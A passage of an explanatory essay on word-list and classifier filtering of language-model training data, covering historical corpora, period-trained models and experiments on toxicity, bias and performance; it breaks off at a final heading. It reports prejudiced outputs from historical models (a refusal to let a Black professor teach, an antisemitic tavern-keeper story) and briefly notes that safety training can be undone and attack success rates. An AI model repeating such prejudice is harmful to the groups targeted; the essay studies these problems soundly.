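*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) comes closer to the word-list problem, because the same slurs appear in both groups of texts it tests. It uses 144 short texts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Half are misogynistic abuse and half condemn such abuse. The researchers masked the slurs, so the classifiers had to rely on the surrounding words. The best of several simple classifiers flagged none of the 72 condemning texts and missed 14 of the 72 abusive ones. Only expressions such as "galat" ("wrong") and "band karo" ("stop it") could separate the two groups, and the court record and the linguistics paper also lack such expressions.

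GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. But *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that hate speech detectors still misclassified tweets that quoted or mentioned hate.

### Dogs in the newspaper

Old books and newspapers pose a different problem. When Arnett and colleagues examined Common Corpus in 2024, it was the largest public-domain collection for training language models. It consists mostly of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century books and periodicals, many of them digitized with optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts page images into text.

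In one set of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many instances of "bitch", and every one referred to a female dog or another animal. Filtering these newspapers with a modern word list that includes "bitch" would therefore remove articles about animals.

OCR adds errors of its own. Until about 1800, printers often used a long s that looks much like an f, and scanning software regularly turns the word "suck" in an old book into an obscenity. A misread letter can also hide a word that is on the list. Toxicity classifiers, which are trained on clean modern web text, become less accurate as OCR errors increase. The classifier that Arnett and colleagues tested also gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters, which in a newspaper may only be headlines.

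Over-filtering also does more harm to historical collections, because the supply of old text is fixed. Much of that text is also in poor condition. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compared models trained on different transcriptions of the same old texts. For the same amount of computing, models trained on ordinary OCR achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions.

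A word list may also pick the wrong pages in historical newspapers. *HALTT* (2026), a study of how offensive words change over time, uses a newspaper collection of about 1.08 billion sentences. The newspapers' editorial standards mostly confined openly offensive language to rare direct quotations. If that is typical, a list of slurs would remove quotations from witnesses and politicians but leave the prejudice that editors expressed politely.

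### Warn or rewrite

Arnett and colleagues built a replacement for the web filters, in three stages:

1. Llama 3.1, a language model, scored two million passages from 0 to 3 on each of five subjects: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence.
2. The researchers used about 640,000 of these passages to train Celadon, a small classifier that does the same scoring roughly forty times as fast.
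3. They added up each text's five scores to decide what to do with it. Texts with low totals stay as they are. A total of 4 to 6, or a 3 in a single subject and nothing elsewhere, counts as mild toxicity. A total of 7 or more sends the text back to Llama for scrutiny.

They planned to add a content warning to the milder offending texts, explaining what is wrong with them, and to have Llama rewrite the worst, without deleting any.

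Under this scheme, a court record can score 0, the score for text that mentions a stereotype or an act of violence objectively, without promoting it. The people who scored the first examples also disregarded slurs on purpose, so that the classifier, unlike a word list, wouldn't be too sensitive to particular words.

The way the scores are added up is less convincing. No subject can contribute more than 3 points, so a text has to score on at least three subjects to reach 7. A purely racist tirade, however vicious, scores 3 and counts as mild, while a sermon that is moderately rude about women, foreigners, Catholics and the disabled scores 8 and goes for scrutiny. The human check also covered only 15 passages, and Celadon agreed with Llama's scores only about 70 to 75% of the time once the researchers weighted the rare scores fairly.

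A warning works much like the label on a slur in a dictionary, and leaves the words unchanged. Rewriting is riskier because the result can pass for the original. Llama is instructed to remove every trace of toxicity but keep the original's style, tone and word choice as far as possible, so a successful rewrite looks like a genuine newspaper column of 1890. The altered Basel Talmud misled readers for centuries in the same way. A model trained on rewritten columns would learn that the newspapers of 1890 were less toxic than they were. The instructions also call for a record of the changes, which helps a researcher who consults it but not a model trained only on the new version.

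### Models that stop in 1913

Some researchers want the prejudice left in the training data. They train language models only on text from before a chosen date, so that later writing doesn't influence the model. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) describes how this could be used to study whether novels about the independent "New Woman" changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century. A researcher could train models with and without those novels and compare them.

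A modern model told to imitate the period does it badly. Underwood and colleagues matched the style more successfully with GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 in HathiTrust, a shared digital library. When they asked experts whether various models' answers were plausible for 1914, one difficulty was "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough". If the most ethnocentric pages were deleted before training, the model could not be used to answer that question. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, similarly want their model, Ranke-4B, to reproduce the moral judgments of its period as well as its beliefs.

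The makers of three recent models describe what they decided about offensive matter:

| Model | Training text | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | English before 1931, 260 billion tokens | Warned users at release, then added a program that flags offensive answers |
| TypewriterLM | English from 1700 to 1913, 54 billion tokens | Promised safety warnings and guardrails with future releases |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish from 1800 to 1918, 3.1 billion words | Kept the prejudice on purpose, with terms of use |

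*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text includes 39 million tokens of proceedings from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. C4's rule would presumably remove many of these records. The cleaning steps the paper describes deal with scanning errors and text from after 1913.

Builders of historical corpora also tend to leave the text unchanged and warn users about it. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) and *Institutional Books* (2026) both tell users to expect racism, sexism and colonial attitudes, and the second adds that library catalogue entries can be offensive too. *Open Korean Historical Corpus* (2025) includes North Korean state propaganda for linguistic analysis only, and leaves researchers to deal with the biases when they train a model.

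The Polish project tried to measure the effects of such a decision. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, gave his largest model 2,577 openings that named no national, ethnic or religious group, and 320 of the continuations mentioned one. He read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. If the rest are similar, the model writes something prejudiced in about 1% of its continuations of such openings, though with so few passages read, the true figure could be nearly three times higher or lower. Five modern language models then assessed almost the same set of passages and labelled between 6% and 40% of them prejudiced, depending on the model.

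Given the opening "The Jewish question in Galicia", a smaller version of the model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. Kocur regards such output as both a sign that the model has learned its period properly and a hazard. He recommends against offering the model to the public as a chatbot without a filter and a clear explanation of what it is.

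He did use a word list, but to find anachronisms. Any document containing "gestapo" must be later than 1918, so the filter removes it. He compiled the list carefully, reading candidate words in context in the text it would filter, and rejected more words than he added. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, and the Polish for "Polish People's Republic" appeared in political agitation of 1905 to 1907. For less reliable words, such as "internet", the filter removes a document only if the document's spelling also looks modern.

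### A diary with dots in it

A corpus can also lack passages before any filter runs, because an editor cut them from the book a century ago. For example, Project Gutenberg offers Henry Wheatley's 1890s edition of Samuel Pepys's diary of the 1660s, which leaves out a few passages that, according to its preface, "cannot possibly be printed". Most of them are about sex. In October 1668, Pepys's wife walked in on him with her young companion, Deb Willet. In Wheatley's text, Pepys is embracing the girl, and a row of dots replaces what follows. The complete diary came out between 1970 and 1983 and is still in copyright.

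Copyright therefore favours the expurgated edition. A builder who uses only public-domain text gets the cut version, and the same will happen with any old book whose full text was first printed recently. Historians use the passages Wheatley replaced with dots as evidence of how a powerful man treated the women who worked for him, so a model trained only on Wheatley's edition gets a milder account of Pepys.

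Wheatley told readers that he had cut passages from Pepys's diary, both in the preface and by marking the cuts with dots. A model trained on his edition may still not learn this, because training software usually splits a long book into pieces, and most pieces of the diary won't include the preface. Luo and colleagues also remove publishers' details, editors' credits and similar material from their texts to keep modern information out. Such a rule could easily remove the line on Bowdler's title page that says the plays are cut.

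If the corpus also has a full edition, removing duplicates may remove one of the two. Kocur breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words. He treats two documents as duplicates if the runs they share make up at least 80% of all the different runs in the pair, and he keeps the longest copy. If a cut edition lacks a tenth of the book, in a few large blocks, the two editions share about 90% of their runs, so this method correctly removes the cut edition.

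Altered words are harder to detect. Replacing one word changes up to five runs, because the runs overlap. If an editor replaces one word in every 50, a tenth of the runs in each edition have no match in the other. The overlap is then 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 82%, and the program still treats the editions as duplicates. If the editor replaces one word in every 40, the overlap is 0.875 ÷ 1.125, or about 78%, and the program keeps both. Scanning errors and changes of spelling lower the overlap further, and Kocur warns that his method can't recognise two editions that differ in that way.

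Whether a cut edition is a defect depends on what the model is for. Someone who asks a general chatbot what Iago shouts in the first scene of *Othello* wants Shakespeare's line. For GPT-1914, though, a bowdlerised *Othello* would be good evidence, because many families owned that version in 1900.

One diary doesn't show how common such cuts are in free collections. Finding out would mean comparing a sample of the free texts with modern scholarly editions, which is slow but not difficult. The results would probably vary a great deal by subject, because expurgators had little reason to cut books on topics such as canals.

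### The professor

The case against keeping everything is that old texts contain real abuse, and a model may repeat it without the context a reader in an archive would have, such as the date and the author's name.

Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) give an example in *The Archive is Not a Toy*. A user asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. It replied that it would not, because the association would be injurious to the child, and that Black professors should teach only Black pupils. It also described women as men's intellectual inferiors. According to Polay and colleagues, these answers are closer to the views of the people who got into print, who were mostly white, male and well off. A casual user could mistake the answers for what everyone thought in 1930.

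Talkie's makers had said that adding guardrails would bias the model. Their critics answer that the choice of books had already biased it. One critic, Farr, had advised the team before the release and felt ignored. The flagging program now hides such answers behind a button marked "Show it anyway". Polay and colleagues would prefer a notice that the answer is at best a narrow view of the past. That seems better for a history tool, because users can't tell from a "potentially inappropriate" warning whose opinion the answer reflects.

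Old assumptions can also affect tools that aren't meant for historical work. Media Cloud's *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools* describes a model that was trained on older news and assigns subject labels to new stories. It labelled a story about anti-Asian hate during the COVID-19 pandemic "blacks", apparently because the story contained the word "racism". It recognised coverage of "Black Lives Matter" but missed stories that said only "BLM", an abbreviation newer than its training text. Including modern scholarship in the training data doesn't necessarily prevent such problems. Oxford Internet Institute's *‘We can see a savage’* found AI models describing colonised people as exotic or childlike, although their training material included critical work on colonialism as well as colonial archives.

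These are good reasons to be careful with historical text, but not to filter it with a word list. Neither Talkie's answer about the professor nor the passage about the tavern-keeper contains a slur or an obscenity. A filter that matched offensive words would have deleted the dog show reports and kept the columns that taught the models to write like that.

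## Does filtering make a model safer, and at what cost?

A language model can't easily repeat abuse that it never read. Developers can train a finished model to be polite, but this tends to leave what it learned earlier in place. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that models given further training on inoffensive text produced less abuse unprompted, but could still produce it when given a suitable prompt. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for leaving some abuse in the training data, but also cites evidence that safety training only bypasses the mechanism behind abusive output, and that later training can accidentally bring the abuse back. Anyone who downloads an open model can also do this deliberately. Removing the text before training avoids this problem, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which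 tested removal on medical text, found that it works better as models grow.

Word lists also take little computing power to run on billions of pages, and anyone can read a published list, object to an entry, or rerun the filter and get the same result. It is much harder to inspect why a classifier flags a page, and if the classifier runs on a company's servers, the company can change it without notice. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), which relied on Perspective API, lists this among its limitations.

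These are good arguments for a word list if deleting the matching pages makes a model less abusive. Few researchers have trained models to test this.

### Training with and without the C4 list

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They started from C4 before its word list had been applied. They trained one model on all of this text and another on what remained after the list removed 21% of it. They trained others on text from which they had deleted every document that Perspective scored above a threshold.

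The team tested for toxic output by having each model write 25 continuations of each of a set of openings from real web texts. An opening counted against the model if any continuation scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. A third test used openings about gender, race and religion. The team tested recognition by giving each model extra training on labelled examples and checking how well it separated hateful texts from harmless ones.

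| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Toxic after an offensive opening | Toxic after an inoffensive opening | Average change in toxic output | Average change in recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | – | – |
| Word list | 78.6% | 74.7% | 31.8% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
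| Classifier, threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

The list works, to a degree. The percentages look high because each opening gives the model 25 chances to fail. If all the inoffensive openings were equally risky, the chance that a single continuation was toxic would have fallen from about 2.1% to 1.5%. After an offensive opening, the filtered model still failed three times out of four. One likely reason is that the opening supplies the offensive words, and a model can copy words it rarely or never saw in training.

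The classifier did almost as well as the list while deleting a third less text. The same happened on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources including books and court filings, where the list removed 29% of the text and reduced toxic output by 28%, while the classifier removed 19% and reduced it by 27%. But this comparison favours the classifier, because Perspective was used both to select the text to delete and to score the output. A model trained without the kind of text Perspective rates as toxic will naturally score well on Perspective. Human graders might have found a smaller difference.

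The loss of recognition is small but probably real. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, and their two published sets of scores for unfiltered C4 differ by 1.9 points on one of the four recognition tests, more than the list's effect on that test. Averaged over all four tests, however, the two sets differ by only about 0.1 point, while the list's effect is about 1.6 points. The loss would matter most to someone who wanted to use the model to find hate speech. The best filter for that purpose reversed the usual approach by deleting the least toxic 8% of C4, which improved recognition by 1.4% but increased toxic output by about 16%.

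Filtering with the classifier also reduced scores on questions unrelated to toxicity, by an average of 2% at the 0.5 threshold. Longpre and colleagues note that this may simply be because the model had less text to learn from. Their comparison of these scores doesn't include the word list.

Quality filtering, by contrast, increased toxic output by 11% when it removed the 27% of C4 that least resembled Wikipedia and books. The quality classifier rated books as high-quality text, as the researchers had expected, but books also contained more profanity and sex than the other sources in the Pile.

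### A smaller test with a puzzling result

*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* reports another test of a word list, on models with 355 million parameters. The researchers adapted a list from a Carnegie Mellon University web page rather than using Shutterstock's, and removed words such as "Asian" and "Canadian" that only identify people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the maximum toxicity of the model's output fell from 0.93 to 0.88. The model's score on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 68.0% to 62.2%.

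A loss of nearly six points would far outweigh such a small gain, but the word list may not have caused all of it. When the researchers removed roughly another 4% of the text by a different method, a new model trained on the remainder scored 67.5%, even though none of the pages deleted by the list had been restored. Four other models, each trained on a slightly different selection from the text the list had left, scored between 67% and 69%. The model filtered with the word list alone is the outlier, and it may just have had an unlucky training run.

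A second pair of models, with 128 million parameters, suggests that the list did reduce performance somewhat. The filtered one scored 46.2% on LAMBADA and the unfiltered one 49.0%. The gap was about the same on test passages that contained no listed words. *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered for technical terms, found that its blocklist alone reduced general knowledge scores by less than one percentage point.

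### Classifiers on top of the list

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, started where Google had stopped. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the ordinary C4, which the word list had already filtered, and then trained others on versions that they had filtered again with Perspective. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. (The rates aren't comparable with those of Longpre and colleagues, who generated text differently.)

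| Training text | Documents kept | No opening | Inoffensive opening | Offensive opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, with its word list | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Mild extra filter | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Strict extra filter | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

The first row shows that word-list filtering leaves plenty of toxic output for other methods to remove. The last row shows the effect of trying to remove the rest by filtering alone. The strictly filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, and its LAMBADA score fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

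Filtering raised loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text, by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. The ordinary model had predicted Wikipedia sentences about actors and actresses equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about actresses. Their loss also rose more on sentences about Hispanic Americans than on those about European Americans, and more on tweets in African American English (AAE) than on White-aligned tweets.

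The extra harm in this study came from the classifier. The word list's own effect on models' grasp of minority dialects remains unknown, because every model, including the baseline, was trained on text already filtered by it. Deas and colleagues found that the list removes AAE disproportionately, which makes harm from the list plausible but doesn't measure it.

Welbl and colleagues also had people rate some of the output, and the raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But when Perspective gave a strictly filtered model's output a high toxicity score, the raters usually found nothing wrong with it. Of the continuations from the strictest model that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Tightening the filter further to lower the score may mostly teach the model to avoid mentioning gay people.

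### Changes made after pretraining

A developer can also filter the model's output instead of its training text. Welbl and colleagues had the ordinary C4 model write up to four continuations and return the first one that a separate classifier accepted. The rates of toxic output fell to 1% without a prompt, 5% after an inoffensive prompt and 31% after an offensive one. All three rates were lower than with the strict training filter, and the model kept everything it had learned. These results are a serious argument against filtering the training text for a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers. The argument is less persuasive for a model that people download, because users can switch off the output check.

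Checking the output can still suppress particular subjects, and loss is a poor way to find out. If a check accepts at least a share ε of the texts a model writes, Welbl and colleagues prove that the loss per token on a text of n tokens can't rise by more than

−ln(ε) ÷ n

For a text of 100 tokens and a check that accepts one in four, the limit is 0.014, which is tiny compared with the model's usual loss of about 2.4. The limit holds even if the check always rejects texts about actresses.

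Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of making an already trained model politer. They used a medium-sized version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between. One method, which steers the model away from toxic text as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. The researchers tested another method at different strengths. Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on White-aligned English before any treatment, and almost 400 times at the greatest strength.

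People who compared the models' writing also found that all the treated models were more likely to change the subject when the opening was in AAE. One model, given a tweet about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, switched to a remark about Michigan.

Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods learn from. The people who label such comments often misjudge AAE as toxic, and many truly toxic comments mention minorities, so a program learns to treat both AAE and mentions of minorities as signs of toxicity. A word list has no training examples, so its bias comes instead from the entries people chose and from where those words appear. The 2021 results therefore show a risk of using classifiers, and they are fairly old, since developers now use different methods on much larger models.

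### Adding abuse on purpose

Li and colleagues added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and they trained two models for each mixture. They then tried to make the models politer. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for one of their two sets of openings.

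| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on good example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on text that included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained without it when left untreated, but less toxic after every treatment.

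Their explanation is geometrical. A model represents a concept such as toxicity as a direction in a space with many dimensions. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If each direction v has length 1, the entanglement of concept i is its largest overlap with any other concept j:

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for j ≠ i

A value of 0 means the concept is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it coincides with another. Steering pushes the model away from the toxic direction as it generates text, so it also affects any concept that overlaps with that direction. In a toy model with 12 concepts in four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. For Olmo-1B, the researchers had only indirect evidence. Simple classifiers applied to the model's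 internal state detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan data.

Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the C4 model. Its loss on ordinary web text rose to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the C4 model, and this extra damage accounts for part of its low toxicity score of 2.6. A fairer comparison uses weak steering for the 4chan model, which then had a loss of 2.65 and a toxicity score of 16.3. The C4 model under medium steering had a higher loss, 2.72, and was still more toxic at 28.3, so the basic finding holds. The evidence that the 4chan model is harder to trick into harmful answers is weaker. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the 4chan model and 46% for the C4 model, a gap that could be chance.

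These findings don't show that developers should stop using word lists. Li and colleagues treated C4 as clean text and added concentrated abuse to it. They did not restore the pages that a word list deletes, which include sex education and court reports as well as pornography. If their explanation is right, a model needs clear examples of abuse to learn what abuse is, and a page about contraception wouldn't provide them.

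### Two results from 2026

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), Trhlik, Caines and Buttery studied much smaller models, trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 13. Classifiers labelled 3.1% of the sentences in this supposedly child-friendly corpus as toxic. Removing them made the models less likely to prefer a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences had a smaller effect. Without this control, the change could have come from training on less text rather than from what the filter removed. The BabyLM competition supplies the corpus, and its organisers describe a detoxified replacement in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

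These results favour filtering, but the tests measured stereotypes, not abuse, and classifiers chose the sentences. The models were also tiny, which may matter a good deal. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared raw Common Crawl text with several filtered versions. For a model with 15 million parameters, training on the raw text showed no sign of catching up with training on most of the filtered versions. Larger models eventually predicted text better when trained on the raw version, and the larger the model, the sooner this happened. The study used quality filters and didn't measure toxicity, but it suggests that a filter that helps a small model could hold back a large one trained for long enough.

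### Asterisks and good manners

A list also misses a lot of abuse. Suppose again that "grelk" is a slur and that someone has listed it. C4's rule keeps a page containing any of these:

| On the page | Why it gets through |
|---|---|
| "gr3lk" | A digit has replaced a letter |
| "gr\*lk" | The asterisk counts as punctuation, so the program finds "gr" and "lk" |
| "g r e l k" | The program finds five single letters |
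| "Those people are vermin." | No word is on the list |

A word-list filter misses words disguised with an asterisk. A newspaper article that prints "gr\*lk" out of delicacy stays in the corpus, and so does a troll's post that uses the same spelling to get past a moderator, but a court record that spells the word out is deleted. Allen Walker Read's essay on "fuck", which never prints the word, would have a better chance of surviving than the dictionary entry. A model can still learn from the surviving pages what the disguised word means and how people use it.

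More careful matching could catch many of the disguises but wouldn't help with the last row. Stranisci and colleagues collected 257,210 sentences that had passed the Shutterstock list and three other filters, and ran three guardrails on them. One guardrail marked 2,948 of the sentences, just over 1%, as toxic or demeaning to a group. This figure is only a rough guide to how much abuse gets through, because the two students in the study would have kept most of what the guardrails flagged. But one sentence that passed every filter was an advertisement in which a "young woman of high level" offers a "very exclusive service" to a "courteous, respectful man", all words that are common in harmless text.

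*Mitigating harm* describes a filter for hateful text that contains no listed word. The researchers wrote sentences such as "Black people are inferior to white people" and had a language model calculate how likely each one was to follow a given page. Pages that made such a sentence likely were candidates for removal. Eleven colleagues then read samples and judged 9.4% of the candidates harmful, compared with 0.7% of the other pages, so the method does find some of this text. But 83% of the candidates were harmless, and another 6% discussed or opposed hatred. One of the pages removed was a set of rules asking readers to keep their comments civil.

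Even 0.7% adds up. If C4 had the same proportion of harmful pages, it would contain more than two million of them.

### The missing experiment

Two studies, one by Longpre and colleagues and the other *Mitigating harm*, isolated the effect of a word list by training models that differed only in whether a list had filtered their text. The models date from 2023 and 2021 respectively, have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and had no safety training when the researchers measured their output. No one seems to have published such a test on a current model, although builders still use the list. Gold and colleagues applied it to ELMOD in 2026, partly to improve the model's behaviour.

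A good test would start with one recent crawl, cleaned in every other way, and make four versions of it:

1. The full text.
2. The text without any page that contains a listed word.
3. The text without the same number of randomly chosen pages, matched for length.
4. The text without those matching pages that human readers, or a classifier checked against them, judge to be abusive or pornographic.

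Comparing the second version with the third would separate the effect of the list from the effect of having less text. Trhlik and colleagues used this control. Comparing the second with the fourth would show whether deleting the harmless matches makes a model safer. The crawl should be large enough for every model to train on the same amount of text without repeating pages.

The researchers would train at least three models on each version, because a single run can mislead, as the puzzling LAMBADA score probably did. They would then give all the models the same safety training, because hardly anyone now uses a model without it and because the findings of Li and colleagues suggest that it could change the ranking. People, including members of the groups that abuse usually targets, should grade the output. The tests should also cover abilities the list is likely to damage, such as answering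 questions about sexual health, understanding AAE in transcripts of real speakers, and telling the use of a slur from a quotation of one.

That makes 12 models. Li and colleagues also trained 12, each in less than 12 hours on 16 processors. A university could afford this with models of a billion parameters. Repeating the experiment with 2.7 billion parameters, the size of ELMOD, would show whether the result changes as models grow. If the fourth version were as safe as the second, there would be no safety reason to delete the harmless pages.

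## What can be done instead of deleting every match?

Developers and researchers have tried several ways to remove abusive pages while keeping more of the harmless ones. Some methods still delete whole pages, but fewer of them. Others cut single words, rewrite passages, or keep everything and attach a warning. Most of the evidence comes from text on biology, medicine or history, so it only indirectly shows how these methods would treat the pages that C4's rule deletes.

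### A share of the page

The simplest change is to count matches and delete a page only when listed words make up too much of it. BigScience, an open research project, did this for ROOTS, the corpus in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages that it used to train the BLOOM model. It applied the rule to web text in 13 of the human languages (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023, *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*). Native speakers of each language chose the cut-off using a tool that showed what each setting would remove.

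The project also revised the lists. Contributors started from existing ones and kept only words that people associate with pornography and always use in a sexual sense. They were told to remove every word with a medical, scientific or everyday use, every insult, and every word for race or sexual orientation. If they did so, neither "sex" nor "lesbian" could count against a page.

The filter removed about 1% of the documents in each language, while C4's filter removed 7.6%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, because the lists and the crawl were different too. Editing the list may well have saved more pages than the threshold did, and it is the easier change to make.

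The drawback is that ROOTS's filter does little about hate speech, since its lists contain no insults. It was meant to remove pornographic spam, and contributors were supposed to let some through rather than delete good pages. Some evidently got through, because the filtered web text still had more listed words than the project's hand-picked sources.

Thresholds can also miss a short offending passage in a long text. Suppose an 80,000-word novel has one pornographic chapter of 3,000 words, and one word in 20 of that chapter is on the list. That makes 150 listed words, or about one in 530 for the whole book, so a cut-off of one in 200 keeps the whole novel, including that chapter. The Italian revisers who tore out a leaf only when it had too many offending passages avoided this problem by applying their threshold to each leaf. A builder can do the same by splitting long documents before counting.

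### A second reader

A word list can also serve as a first check, with a classifier or a person making the decision. *Deep Ignorance*, which used a list of technical terms from biology, worked in two stages:

1. A program searches each document for listed terms. If it finds fewer than two, the document stays and nothing else examines it. About 92% of the main pretraining documents passed at this point.
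2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to be about the unwanted subject. Documents above a set probability go.

Running a classifier over an entire corpus takes a lot of computing, but here it had to process only about one document in twelve. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model, and took a day and a half on 80 processors. In the last stage of pretraining, the classifier kept nearly half of the documents that the list would have deleted.

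The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed no apparent loss of general ability. This is reassuring about filtering, but it doesn't show that the spared documents were useful, because the version that used the list throughout did about equally well on the general tests. The two-stage version also used its classifier for only the last 50 billion of 550 billion training tokens.

A second reader can restore a page that the list wrongly flagged, but can't find abuse that the list missed. It may also have some of the list's biases, as the audits of toxicity classifiers suggest. Offensiveness is probably harder to recognise than biology. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* recommends combining a narrow word list with its own method, in which a language model estimates how well a hateful test sentence would fit a page. The method needed a model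 with 1.5 billion parameters, because models a quarter of that size or smaller didn't reliably find the right pages. It reads only the first few hundred words, so it would miss abusive comments below a recipe. It also found harmful text better with test sentences about politics than with ones about sexism or homophobia.

People are better than a classifier at rechecking difficult pages, as library staff in Huntsville did when their search listed an author named Gay. But reading the 30 million documents that C4's list removed would take 500,000 hours at a minute each, or a year's work for about 250 people. Human readers can instead check a sample, or the pages on which the classifier is unsure, and they need a clearer rule for this than the Naval Academy's reviewers had.

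### Hiding words and passages

Often only a small part of a page is objectionable. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a filter that works on lines of text in OSCAR, the web collection that ROOTS drew on. The filter keeps runs of neighbouring lines together so that what is left still reads as a document. The same approach would let a dataset builder cut an obscene comment and keep the article above it.

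Rathi and Radford filter single tokens instead of whole documents. They mention that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scraps quoted in English documents, which suggests that a model can learn a good deal from very short passages. Deleting a whole document to remove such a passage wastes the rest of the text. Their classifier therefore scores each token separately, using the words on both sides, because "virus" may be a medical term or a computing term. They then apply either loss masking, in which the model reads the unwanted token but isn't trained to predict it, or removal, in which a placeholder replaces the token so that the model never reads it.

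Researchers compared filtering tokens with deleting whole documents by trying to keep medical knowledge out of a model without damaging its knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens harmed biology less than deleting documents did. At the largest size tested, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the model trained with documents deleted.

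Filtering is unlikely to produce such numbers for offensive language. A model trained without medical words will learn little medicine, but most of the words in "those people are vermin" also appear on thousands of harmless pages. Rathi and Radford make a similar point about refusals. After they trained their models to decline medical questions, those trained on text without the medical tokens declined about twice as many as an unfiltered model did, and still answered other questions. They suspect the models only had to recognise words they had hardly ever seen. Abuse is harder to recognise because most of its words are familiar.

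Loss masking might still suit slurs. The model reads the masked words, so it can form some idea of them. That is a drawback for dangerous knowledge, but a builder worried about slurs may want the model to see how people use a slur, in friendship or in anger, without being trained to write it. No one seems to have tested this, and a model might still copy a slur that a user had typed.

The method depends heavily on its classifier. Rathi and Radford's token classifier scored 0.89 on F1, a common measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and a similar classifier for whole documents scored 0.94. When they deliberately corrupted some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filtering much less effective. The censors who inked single words out of Hebrew books also had trouble choosing which words to remove.

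### One leaflet, three filters

A 300-word leaflet about chlamydia for teenagers might contain the word "sex" twice, in "You can catch chlamydia from sex without a condom" and in "If you have had sex without one, a clinic can test you free of charge". C4's rule would delete the leaflet. The table shows what three of the alternatives would do, using the same list.

| Method | What stays in the corpus | Why |
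|---|---|---|
| Delete above one listed word in 200 | Nothing | Two words in 300 is one in 150 |
| Send pages with two matches to a classifier | All 300 words, or nothing | It depends on whether the classifier recognises health advice |
| Replace listed words with a placeholder | 298 words | "You can catch chlamydia from ▢ without a condom" |

The threshold fails because the leaflet is short. Under ROOTS's stricter instructions for choosing words, "sex" would not be on the list, so the whole leaflet would stay.

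The third method keeps over 99% of the words, but the reader needs the two missing ones to learn how the infection spreads. If only one leaflet were treated this way, a model could guess the words from other pages. If the whole corpus were, the model would never see anyone write "sex" and would probably answer a teenager's question about it badly. Cutting the two sentences would be worse, since they contain the most useful advice in the leaflet. Hiding single words is therefore reasonable for slurs but works poorly for ordinary vocabulary, which is another reason to edit the list first.

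### A family edition by machine

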